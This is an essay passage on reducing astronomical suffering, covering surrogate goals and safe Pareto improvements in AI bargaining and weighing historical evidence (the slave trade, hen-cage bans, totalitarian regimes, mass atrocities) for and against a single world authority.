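Rivals may be able to remove most of the harm from threats without a common ruler. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one method in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it "surrogate goals" the following year, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a business owner, Bob, whose competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob hands the negotiation to an AI agent and makes it care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the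 agent refuses and the competitor carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

In the threat game, the threatener would still carry out one threat in five, but nobody would suffer. The average loss to targets would fall from 28 to 8 per threat. The threatener would lose nothing, so it would have no reason to object, and Clifton would make the surrogate slightly easier to threaten to give the threatener a reason to switch.

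A surrogate goal works only if the agent takes threats against it exactly as seriously as threats against what it really cares about. An agent that remembers that no real harm will follow may refuse more often. If it refused half of all surrogate threats, the threatener could expect 5 − 0.5k instead of 8 − 0.2k, and would go back to threatening what Bob really cares about. The threatener also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, which is difficult to show when an AI's goals are hard to inspect. Clifton also raises the possibility that an agent would adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, and give up more at every step because each new goal has to be a little more attractive to threaten.

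Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing a model to adopt this surrogate goal worked badly. Training the model further on examples worked well, as did splitting the task into three separate steps, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and then answered the translation without knowing that there had been a surrogate. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, changing behaviour in situations without threats by at most about 1–5%.

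The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old by 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiment suggests that the first requirement is achievable, but it didn't test credibility, because it covered only the target's side and no threatener had to decide whether to believe that a surrogate goal was genuine.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A change to how agents bargain is "safe" if it guarantees such an improvement however they would have bargained otherwise, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

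*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Before playing for real, the players commit to act on the result of a version played on paper, in which each writes "dare" or "swerve". They choose the consequences so that every payoff becomes half its old value plus 2.5. Two dares now give each player −2, two swerves give each 4, and a single dare gives 5 to the player who dares and 3 to the other. The incentives have the same structure as before, so both players should choose on paper as they would have on the road, and nobody does worse.

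The players reach the better payoffs partly because one of them makes a move they would never have made without compensation, and the two share the proceeds. When both write "dare", they draw lots, crashing with probability 5/12 and swerving otherwise. The arrangement therefore makes a crash after a double dare less than half as likely, but still possible.

Another version applies after bargaining has failed. The programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) negotiate as they would have anyway, and if the result is a harmful conflict, they replace it with something better for both, such as honouring the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni says that under certain assumptions, agents would each choose a version that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other side's demands. The assumptions are demanding. For example,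 the agents must commit simultaneously and be able to verify what the others would have done in different circumstances.

Recent theory has mostly tried to widen the range of games in which a safe improvement exists. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) is about how to infer that one game is safely better than another without predicting how people would play either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that their additions, especially side payments, made improvements available in many more randomly generated games than earlier methods had. If the players can also sell a bet on the result to an outsider, an improvement exists in essentially any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. But random games are a poor sample of real conflicts, and in an interstellar war there might be no outsiders to bet with.

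In an agenda published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, DiGiovanni writes that advanced AIs will probably use such methods without prompting, but that this isn't certain enough to rely on. If conflict did less damage, each side might demand more, much as insurance can make people careless, and rivals who foresaw this would refuse to take part. People could also rule the methods out by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and then a war might kill everyone who could approve a surrogate goal.

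These methods help only where harm is a means to something else. An agent that wants revenge will not accept burning money as a substitute for its enemy's pain, and a sadist has even less reason to. A singleton with good enough policing could stop both, if neither controlled it. Ordinary extortion is a weaker reason to want a singleton, because rivals who could commit to safe Pareto improvements would get much of the same protection without fighting a war over who should rule.

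## The argument that one authority could protect every sentient being

Rivals that learned to bargain well might stop fighting, but their bargains would protect only those whom at least one of them cared about. Two peaceful powers could each run farms or computers full of suffering minds without quarreling over it. The case for universal enforcement is that a single authority could protect these victims anywhere, even in the territory of a ruler who wanted to keep everyone out.

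### Cruelty behind strong borders

In his list of risk factors for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann suggests that technology favouring defence may be a bigger worry for s-risks than technology favouring attack. Strategists usually fear the latter, because a power that can safely strike first may be tempted to. But a ruler whom nobody can attack has no reason to fear punishment for cruelty at home, which leaves the minds inside the ruler's borders unprotected.

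Baumann's rough impression is that attackers had the advantage in the Stone Age, when raiders could ambush a neighbouring tribe, that castles later gave defenders the advantage, and that modern weapons have shifted it back toward attackers. If several powers settle the universe, the distances between them could make defence strong again.

His argument assumes that outsiders would deter cruelty if they could, but they have seldom tried very hard. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999) found only one clear case in modern history of a state making large sacrifices for foreigners on moral grounds. The United States withdrew from Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers. Strong defence would therefore remove a protection that is already weak.

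A singleton's main advantage here may be that intervention requires less sacrifice. Suppose outsiders value ending a cruel practice at 5 units but would lose 20 by invading. They will stay out even if they are certain to win. If the territory had no army and inspectors could end the practice at a loss of 1 unit, the same mild concern would be enough to make them act.

### A few basic rules

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features: states cannot reliably prevent crimes within their borders, the world has no reliable way to solve its global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some will want to do terrible things. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his argument, he would consider policing adequate only if surveillance and interception made it virtually impossible for a small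 group to break the law, particularly by doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.

The same gaps would protect someone who tormented digital minds. A singleton could close them without getting everyone to agree on much. Baumann thinks basic rules, such as bans on deliberate harm and on threats to cause it, could prevent the worst outcomes, and most people would give up little by following them. Two factions with opposite ideas of a good life can both pursue those ideas without torturing anyone, and the rules would give each some protection from the other.

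A ban on deliberate harm would not prevent incidental suffering, such as that of caged hens. To protect the hens, a government has to regulate an industry that many people profit from, which requires more agreement than banning torture does. Baumann hopes that better technology will make such protection cheaper, as better methods of stunning animals before slaughter already do.

Either kind of rule would be hard to enforce for digital minds. An inspector would need access to any computer large enough to run them and a way to tell how the minds felt. Baumann also says it is unclear whether anyone could adequately police powerful autonomous AIs.

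### The haven problem

Even excellent policing in most of the world may achieve little if people can move a banned practice elsewhere. Suppose 100 jurisdictions each have an equal share of a cruel industry, and 99 of them ban it. Suffering falls by 99% if the industry cannot move, but hardly at all if it can move freely to the last jurisdiction.

Most real industries lie somewhere between these extremes. If a fraction m of the banned activity moves to wherever it is still legal, the suffering that remains after 99 bans, as a share of the original amount, is

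0.01 + 0.99m.

| Share of banned activity that moves | Suffering left if 90 ban it | Suffering left if 99 ban it | Suffering left if all 100 ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 91% | 90.1% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last ban removes only 1% of the original suffering if none of the activity can move, but about 90% if nine-tenths of it can. This is the best argument for an authority that covers every jurisdiction. An authority over all 100 would eliminate 90% of the suffering even if a tenth of the industry carried on illegally, while the 99 separate bans would eliminate only about 10% even if perfectly enforced.

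As other jurisdictions join, the last one also gains more from staying out, because it gets the business they have driven away. An agreement among many powers is therefore most fragile when nearly all of them have joined.

How far digital minds would follow this pattern depends on how easily their owners could move them. A digital worker needs only a computer, not the land, buildings and feed that an egg farm needs, so its owner could send a copy abroad in moments, make a million more there, and sell the work back to customers at home. Although a country can inspect foreign farms before it admits their eggs, a customer who buys a piece of analysis may see nothing of the mind that produced it.

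A haven for cruelty could matter even if no activity moved there from elsewhere. If each of 100 jurisdictions were a star system full of digital minds, a single one that allowed cruelty could hold an astronomical amount of suffering. Bans in the other 99 would greatly reduce the expected amount of suffering but would not eliminate the risk of astronomical suffering.

### The Atlantic slave trade

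Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best historical test of what one strong power can do about havens. Kaufmann and Pape studied it as the most expensive moral effort any state has made for people abroad in modern history. They estimated that it cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, including lost trade, higher sugar prices, naval patrols and the compensation Parliament paid to slave owners. About 5,000 British people also died, mostly of disease. By comparison, untied development aid from rich countries averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996.

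Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow, but ships of other nations took over much of the trade. Between 1811 and 1850 slavers still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade, compared with 771,000 arrivals in the 1790s. By the late 1840s the number of people shipped from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 a year, close to the peak of the 1780s.

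Rival empires kept the slave trade open mainly by protecting ships that flew their flags. The law of the sea gave merchant ships such strong rights of passage that the Royal Navy could rarely search a foreign slave ship without a treaty. Most governments agreed in principle to end the trade but refused effective searches, which they saw as an attack on their sovereignty or a cover for British control of the seas. Slavers switched to whichever flag still protected them. History Today's *The Survival of the Nefarious Slave Trade* describes twenty ships that a British court in Sierra Leone condemned in 1810. They flew Portuguese or Spanish flags but had American and British owners.

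Sugar production also shifted in the 35 years after abolition, falling by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripling in competing slave economies. In 1846 Parliament ended the duties that had favoured sugar from British colonies, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba grew sharply. British customers were now helping to finance the slave trade while Britain paid for patrols against it.

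The patrols themselves had limited success. At the campaign's height, they occupied over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to an archival study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* gives a similar figure for the number freed, and an estimate of 3.2 million people exported by slavers over the same period, so the navy freed roughly one person for every twenty shipped.

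Enforcement inside the havens finally worked. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil acted against the trade that September, closing the largest remaining market. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic trade, while Marginal Revolution calls the patrols "at best only modestly successful". The two judgements are compatible, because Kaufmann and Pape also count British pressure on other governments.

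Britain could do this to Brazil because Brazil was weak. When Britain claimed a right in 1841 to check ships flying the American flag, fierce opposition made it back down. It also withdrew from Cuban waters in 1858 for fear that the United States would seize the island. The Americans agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, and Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867. An authority without powerful rivals could have acted decades earlier. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes more cautiously from the campaign that liberals should use force sparingly, though the alternatives are unlikely to offer easy solutions either.

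The same history also raises a serious objection to the argument for a singleton. If one power had ruled the Atlantic in 1790, it might well have been Britain, the leading slave trader. The House of Commons rejected abolition in 1791, and the Lords shelved the bills that the Commons passed over the next two years. Rivalry also helped the abolitionists once opinion had shifted. After Napoleon brought slavery back to the French colonies in 1802, Britain could use abolition to show its moral superiority, and foreign resistance later strengthened its resolve.

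### Hens in cages

In 1999 the European Union passed a law banning conventional "battery" cages for laying hens from January 2012. Farmers could still use furnished cages, which must have a nest, a perch and at least 750 square centimetres per hen, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper.

Inside the EU, central enforcement worked, though slowly. The European Commission began proceedings against thirteen member states that had missed the deadline, and took Greece and Italy to court. According to *Do countries comply with EU animal welfare laws*, half of member states were late, but all now appear to comply. The EU is nothing like a singleton, but its members had already accepted its courts, so it could enforce its rules on them in a way that Britain rarely could on a foreign empire.

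The results outside the EU were mixed. In *Unconstrained Trade* (2021), the economist Shon Ferguson looked for signs that farmers had sold their banned cages abroad. Ferguson compared exports of poultry equipment from 25 EU countries with their exports of other farm machinery, before and after each country's ban. Over the five years up to the year of a ban, exports of poultry equipment to countries outside the EU rose 43% relative to exports of other farm machinery.

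The law had allowed farmers to sell old cages, and buyers in Africa and Asia had shown interest. But the trade data don't separate used cages from new ones, or battery cages from other poultry equipment, so the evidence is indirect. Ferguson also points out that the exported cages might have replaced something worse.

Most egg production stayed in Europe rather than moving to what Ferguson calls "low animal welfare havens". Imports rose briefly in 2012 and then fell. In most years they were between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes, well under 1% of the about 7 million tonnes produced in the EU.

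Tariffs help to explain why. Wageningen University & Research's *EU egg sector not competitive with Ukraine and USA* estimates that EU rules on welfare, the environment and food safety made up 14% of the cost of producing eggs on farms in 2021. Ukraine, India and Argentina had no welfare laws for hens. Egg powder is cheap to ship, but import levies protected European farmers from lower-cost competitors.

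Britain's egg imports suggest what can happen without such levies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain and the EU suspended tariffs on Ukrainian goods to support the country's economy. The British Egg Industry Council, which represents producers who compete with imports, says in a report covered by Poultry News that annual egg imports have grown from 1 billion to 1.6 billion since 2021, with much of the growth coming from Ukraine and Poland. Poland is subject to the EU's ban on battery cages, so Ukraine's use of them can explain only part of the increase. According to Poultry News, Britain will keep admitting Ukrainian eggs without tariffs or quotas until at least March 2028, including eggs from cages that British farmers are banned from using.

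Egg production moved more clearly in the United States. Research that Ferguson cites found that California's 2015 cage law reduced the state's egg production and its number of laying hens by about 35%, and that eggs from other states made up the difference. This need not have meant worse lives for hens, because California also applied its standard to eggs from elsewhere. A large market can protect some animals outside its borders, as long as it can check how they live. The EU is trying something similar by linking freer trade with Ukraine to progress on standards, according to Food Ingredients First.

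The battery-cage ban is weaker evidence for a singleton than the slave trade is. It protected most of the hens it was meant to protect without a world authority, because eggs were fairly hard to transport and governments controlled their borders. Digital workers could probably be moved out of a government's reach more easily, much as slave ships escaped enforcement by changing flags.

### Whom the law protects

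A rule enforced in every jurisdiction still helps only those it covers. If a singleton had enforced the European standard for hens worldwide in 2012, every caged hen would have had 750 square centimetres of space but would still have been caged. Bostrom's standard for policing, which concerns acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, wouldn't help these hens either, because far fewer people strongly oppose factory farming and most people pay for it.

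Public disapproval of a practice is also not enough to end it. Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet Kaufmann and Pape find no significant movement against it until the 1780s. A court ruling in 1772 freed any slave who reached British soil, but British ships kept carrying slaves elsewhere for another 35 years. When Parliament later abolished slavery itself, it compensated the owners.

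The abolitionists were never a majority. Their core supporters were Protestants outside the established Church, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption at home that would bring God's punishment on England. They succeeded because the main parties were evenly matched and needed either their votes or the respectability of their cause. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that rulers are more likely to make such bargains when their hold on power is insecure.

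A singleton's leaders would have less need to please a small group of reformers, unless its constitution made them compete for support, which weakens the case for a singleton. However, a singleton would give up less by pursuing reform. Kaufmann and Pape note that a state that spends resources on a moral cause abroad becomes weaker relative to its rivals, and a singleton has no rivals. Its leaders could therefore act on compassion more easily but might face less pressure to do so. If they faced none, universal enforcement would protect nobody, and the same powers could just as well be used to enforce cruelty.

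### Enforcement across space

Even a well-intentioned authority could not respond quickly to abuse in a distant colony. If a colony 1,000 light years away began torturing its inhabitants, the news would take 1,000 years to arrive, and help would take at least another 1,000 years to get there. Digital minds that ran a thousand times faster than human ones would experience at least two million years of suffering in that time.

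Distance does make havens less attractive to cruel industries that serve customers at home. A firm cannot usefully send its workers to a star 1,000 light years away if the results take a thousand years to come back, so these industries would have to stay fairly close, within the singleton's reach. Colonies that cause suffering for their own purposes are harder cases.

Baumann's argument about strong defence also applies most directly to such a colony, because distance protects its ruler from a singleton as well as from rival powers. A singleton could try to avoid the problem by sending a guardian with every group of settlers, probably an AI with fixed goals and enough force to uphold a few basic rules. This would fit Bostrom's definition, since a singleton needs no central office. But a guardian that failed would be very hard to remove.

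Suppose there are ten million colonies, 10% of which would turn cruel if left alone, and guardians cut this share to 1%. The number of cruel colonies would fall from a million to 100,000, and expected suffering would fall by 90%. But if the failures are independent, astronomical suffering would still almost certainly occur somewhere. If all the guardians shared a design flaw, they might all fail together.

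All this assumes that the singleton exists before settlers leave, since it might never catch up with anyone who left earlier. Humanity could avoid this danger by not settling other worlds. According to Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settlement would be so dangerous that humanity should refrain even if it becomes able to do it. Crawford, who favours space settlement, considers this the most controversial part of Deudney's analysis. A ban on leaving would also face the haven problem, because it would have to bind every group capable of launching a ship.

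## The argument that no one could check or escape a bad singleton

An authority strong enough to stop cruelty anywhere could also stop anyone from interfering with its own cruelty. Bostrom himself raises this as a major risk. A single state can turn bad too, but he writes that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad".

Putting everyone under one government doesn't by itself raise expected suffering. If each of 100 equal states has a 10% chance of turning cruel, ten of them will do so on average. A singleton with the same 10% chance would be cruel everywhere or nowhere, but the expected suffering is the same. So the argument also needs the premise that a singleton is more likely to turn bad than an ordinary state is, or that it would stay bad for longer. Bostrom's list of what limits a bad state today supports the second premise.

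### What limits a bad state now

A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors. Other states may invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may emigrate, which saves them and deprives their rulers of workers and soldiers. Technology and scientific discoveries from abroad eventually reach it and make up for some of what the government has held back. Its people can also see what they are missing by looking at flourishing societies elsewhere, which may inspire reform or revolution.

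All five processes depend on outsiders. A singleton would have no competitor to overtake it and no foreign army to threaten it. Its subjects would have nowhere to flee, no source of ideas beyond its control, and nothing to compare it with except the past.

But these processes protect some victims much better than others. Competition weakens wasteful states but not necessarily cruel ones, and a state that ran on suffering digital workers might even overtake its kinder neighbours. Emigration helps only those who can leave, which excludes hens and any digital mind that nobody lets copy itself abroad. Such victims depend mostly on invasion or on reform by others, so they would lose less protection under a singleton than its human subjects would.

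### Why totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the fullest version of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Totalitarian governments try to control almost every part of life. The worst of them killed tens of millions of people, but none of the main ones lasted very long, and Caplan asks whether such governments are inherently short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

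Caplan rejects the idea that totalitarian regimes fell because their policies failed. Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions to death, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler lost power only through military defeat, and Caplan thinks a less aggressive foreign policy would have let him rule for life, as Stalin and Mao did.

Their successors loosened control. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Gorbachev's modest reforms grew until the Soviet Union collapsed. Caplan thinks the most important reason was probably the existence of freer, richer countries. Senior officials were especially likely to see those countries for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system.

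A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with the outside world, as Communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from others, falls behind, and may grow so weak that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A world totalitarian government would escape this dilemma because it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make the regime more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid dangerous change".

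Caplan adds that if a few totalitarian states divided the world, as in Orwell's *1984*, they would also be more stable than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, because their officials would see nothing better abroad. A multipolar world therefore provides this check only if some of its powers are decent. The more independent countries there are, the more likely one of them is to liberalise and make the rest look bad.

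His explanation may overstate the influence of foreign examples. Stalin had killed many senior members of his own party, so those who outlived him had good reason to end the terror, whatever they knew about life in the West. A singleton's officials might want to be safe from their ruler for the same reason.

Caplan also concedes that future technology could make totalitarian rule less violent. If drugs or genetic engineering made people docile, their rulers would have little need for brutality. Most people would find that future appalling, but it might contain little suffering.

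### Caplan's estimate

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not decrease. He can therefore give the world at most about a one in five chance of uniting in that time, because a 20% chance of uniting would already account for the full 5%.

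Much of the gap between 25% and 0.1% follows from the definition, because a world totalitarian government can hardly exist while the world has as many countries as it does today. To show how dangerous unification is, a fair comparison would also count the people who live under separate totalitarian states in a divided world, but Caplan does not estimate how many there would be. He admits that his numbers involve guesswork. On his Econlib blog (2008), he wrote that readers who feared for their own future because of the chapter were taking him too seriously.

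Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan expects any world government to begin as a democracy, but he fears that it would decay later, when no free country would be left to act as a "safety valve". He thinks it highly implausible that one nation could instead take over the world through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology, because others would learn of it too soon. If he is wrong, the first world government might not be democratic even at the start.

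Others who take the danger seriously also doubt it is likely. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, guesses that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50%. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. These obstacles make a bad singleton less likely to form, but any singleton has by definition already overcome most of them.

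In its profile *‘S-risks’*, 80,000 Hours raises the further possibility that a perpetual dictatorship might settle space, which could make the suffering astronomical.

### Despotism and the power to leave

Kant was already warning against a world state at the end of the eighteenth century. In *Perpetual Peace*, he argues that peace should come from a balance among vigorously competing powers, not from a despotism that weakens them all. In a passage reproduced in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, he grants that separate states live in a condition of war unless a federation prevents it, but he still prefers this to a single power that outgrows the others and becomes a "universal monarchy". He argues that laws lose their vigour as a government's territory expands, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that destroys the seed of good and finally collapses into anarchy.

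Kant and Caplan disagree about whether a global despotism would last. If Kant is right, a universal monarchy would eventually fall apart, which would limit how long its cruelty continued but might also bring back war. He reasoned that laws weaken as a government expands. Modern communications make that argument less convincing on Earth, but the long delays in communicating between stars would revive it. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), a study of Kant's position, links the danger of despotism to a world state established by coercion, so a union that states joined freely might avoid it.

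*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives a more general account of what people lose when they cannot leave. He observed that people whose firm, club or country is getting worse can either leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Complaints often carry more weight when the people complaining could leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most may be the first to go.

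Hirschman later found both effects in East Germany. For decades the regime's critics had left for the West, which weakened the opposition at home. But in 1989 a new wave of departures helped set off the protests that brought the regime down.

Critics of a singleton could not emigrate, which might strengthen the opposition. But they would have to speak up knowing that they had nowhere to flee if they failed. The Cato Institute also expects voters to have less control over a world government than over a national one, because it thinks voter ignorance, already a problem in national elections, would get worse.

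### How mass atrocities end

How much a singleton's subjects would lose by having no chance of outside help depends on how often outsiders have stopped cruelty. In *How very massive atrocities end*, Conley and Hazlett (2021) examined all 43 episodes since 1945 in which a government or armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians.

| How the killing ended | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The perpetrators achieved their aims | 16 | 37% |
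| The perpetrators kept power but changed their methods | 16 | 37% |
| Someone defeated the perpetrators militarily | 11 | 26% |

Armed foreign intervention was the main reason that only four episodes of mass atrocity ended, or about 9%, and neutral peacekeepers ended none. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* reports that domestic forces inflicted most of the defeats. Rescue may also come too late. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* reports that killing that ended as the perpetrators had planned lasted 3.9 years on average, compared with 7.3 years for the rest.

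Outside forces may have contributed less to some famous rescues than people think. International troops went to East Timor in 1999 to stop militia violence, but Smith and Jarvis (2018), in *Ending Mass Atrocities*, find that this wave of violence had ended before the troops arrived.

The 9% figure nevertheless understates what outsiders do. The data leave out any atrocity that fear of foreign reaction prevented, or that outsiders stopped before 50,000 people had died. The figure also counts only the main cause of each ending, so it misses cases where outsiders helped in lesser ways. Conley and Hazlett find that international actors often encouraged perpetrators to change their methods, and such endings have become more common in recent decades. *Civil War Termination* (2013) examines 30 randomly selected conflicts and finds fairly strong evidence that changes in foreign intervention commonly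 end civil wars by shifting the military balance.

### Three invasions

In March 1971, Pakistan's army attacked political leaders, students and Hindus in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. *Bangladesh*, a case study from Tufts University, gives a rough best estimate of up to 500,000 deaths, though others put the number as high as three million. Between seven and ten million people fled to India, which trained and armed Bengali fighters. India began a full military intervention on 3 December, after Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, and the Pakistani army surrendered thirteen days later.

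The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in 1975 and set out to remake the whole of society. By one widely used estimate, their policies caused about 1.7 million deaths, 21% of the population. They also attacked Vietnam, and when they began purging their own leaders, some of them fled to Vietnam and asked for military help. Vietnam invaded on Christmas Day 1978 and took the capital within weeks, which ended the mass killing, according to the Tufts University case study.

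Uganda's dictator Idi Amin had killed at least 100,000 people, and perhaps several times as many, when his forces invaded part of Tanzania in 1978. Tufts University's *Uganda* recounts that Tanzania fought at first to regain its territory, then went on to the Ugandan capital. The force that entered the city included 5,000 Tanzanian soldiers and 3,000 Ugandan exiles, according to the news report *Ugandan Capital Falls to Invaders* (April 1979).

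These cases show that outside force and places of refuge can work together. Defectors and exiles need somewhere safe to organise, and a neighbour that wants to install a new government needs people to run it. A singleton's opponents would have no refuge and no outside force to help them.

But all three invaders had motives other than compassion. India's great rival was breaking apart, and Vietnam and Tanzania were fighting governments that had attacked them. A ruler who murders his own people but leaves his neighbours alone is much safer from invasion. This fits Caplan's judgement about Hitler and Kaufmann and Pape's finding that states rarely make large sacrifices for foreigners.

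The results were mixed as well. After Amin fell, Milton Obote returned to power, and estimates collected by Tufts University put the death toll under his second government at between 100,000 and 500,000. Other powers can also protect mass murderers. After their defeat, the Khmer Rouge kept the support of China, the United States and most Western countries, and held Cambodia's seat at the United Nations until 1993.

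Rivalry with foreign states also motivated some of the killing. West Pakistanis regarded Hindus in the East as "Indian" and therefore as traitors. The Khmer Rouge singled out ethnic Vietnamese and carried out their worst massacres near the Vietnamese border. A singleton would have no hostile neighbour, and so one less excuse for persecuting people, although rulers can find enemies at home.

### Where nobody came

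Outsiders did nothing effective to stop the largest of these disasters, Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed 30 million people according to Caplan. No foreign army tried to end it. The world was multipolar throughout, but that gave China's victims almost no protection at the time. On Caplan's account, the outside world mattered mainly later, as an example to Mao's successors.

North Korea is a harder case for anyone who relies on outside checks. Caplan calls it a "hermit kingdom" and predicts that such states will lose to freer neighbours in the long run. But the Kim family has ruled for three generations, since 1948, and kept power through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. South Korea has become vastly richer, but no country has been willing to fight the war needed to remove the Kims, and their nuclear weapons now make such a war far more dangerous.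 Baumann's worry about cruelty behind strong borders applies here. Still, tens of thousands of North Koreans have escaped, which would be impossible under a singleton.

If most future powers were as hard to invade as North Korea, the case against a singleton would rest more heavily on people's ability to emigrate and on the example other powers set, since neither requires anyone to win a war.

### Can a singleton check itself?

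Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. If people and ideas could move freely among its provinces, the badly run ones would lose inhabitants and could learn from the rest. The central government could also intervene in a cruel province.

This would protect well against a bad province but much less well against a bad central government, which could close the internal borders or impose one policy everywhere. Provinces strong enough to resist the central government would threaten its supremacy, and a singleton, by Bostrom's definition, can prevent such threats.

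Dividing power within the central government avoids this difficulty. A parliament, a court and an elected executive could form a single decision-making agency in which each could block the others. In the comments on Caplan's post at Econlib (2005), one reader argued that such a constitution would be harder to overthrow in a world federation, because an aspiring despot would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers and no large army to win over. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave.

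East Pakistan is a discouraging example. Its leading party won the 1970 elections there by a wide margin, and Pakistan's rulers responded by delaying the new assembly and then sending in the army. The voters got a government of their own only after India defeated that army.

Obote's fall shows that a cruel government can also break up from within. Ethnic factions in his army fought over weapons and supplies, many soldiers defected to the rebels, and one of his generals overthrew him in 1985. But by then the killing had gone on for years, and Obote had never fully controlled his forces. Even with foreign help available, rebels have usually lost. According to *Civil War Termination*, they took power in a quarter of wars for control of the central government since 1955, while governments defeated them more than twice as often. A singleton's opponents would have worse odds, especially if new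 technology let its rulers do without human soldiers.

Internal checks might still make a singleton less likely to turn bad, but how much that would help depends on how long its bad periods last. If decent periods last G years on average and bad ones last B years, the share of time under bad rule is B ÷ (G + B). A country with G = 450 and B = 50 would spend 10% of its time under bad rule. A singleton that turned bad equally often but took ten times as long to recover would spend about 53%. To bring that down to 10%, internal checks would have to lengthen its decent periods to 4,500 years on average.

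## The argument that moral errors would become permanent

A singleton could go through a very long bad period even if its leaders were kind, honest and well advised, because they could still fail to give moral weight to some kind of being. Most people who tolerated battery cages bore hens no ill will. A similar mistake about digital minds could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. It might also meet less resistance than tyranny does, because the victims might be programs that cannot even complain, let alone fight back as a tyrant's enemies can.

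The argument depends on two claims: that whoever founds a singleton will probably hold some gravely mistaken moral views, and that the singleton could preserve those views for an extremely long time.

### Why grave errors are likely

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that liberal Western societies are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. Williams counts a wrong as a moral catastrophe only if the harm is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), the scale is comparable to victimising about a million people a year, and many members of society share responsibility.

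One reason to expect such a catastrophe is that nearly every past society had one. People kept slaves, tortured prisoners and persecuted other religions, and many of them believed they were doing right. The Romans thought themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they still crucified people. They had made real progress but could not know how much was still to come, and people today are in much the same position. Williams adds that a generation that avoids every serious moral error will probably have parents who made very few, whereas Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

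The other reason is that there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose someone is 95% confident of each of 15 claims, for example that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, that America's high imprisonment rate is not one, and that the rich world's response to poverty is not one. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so at least one is probably false.

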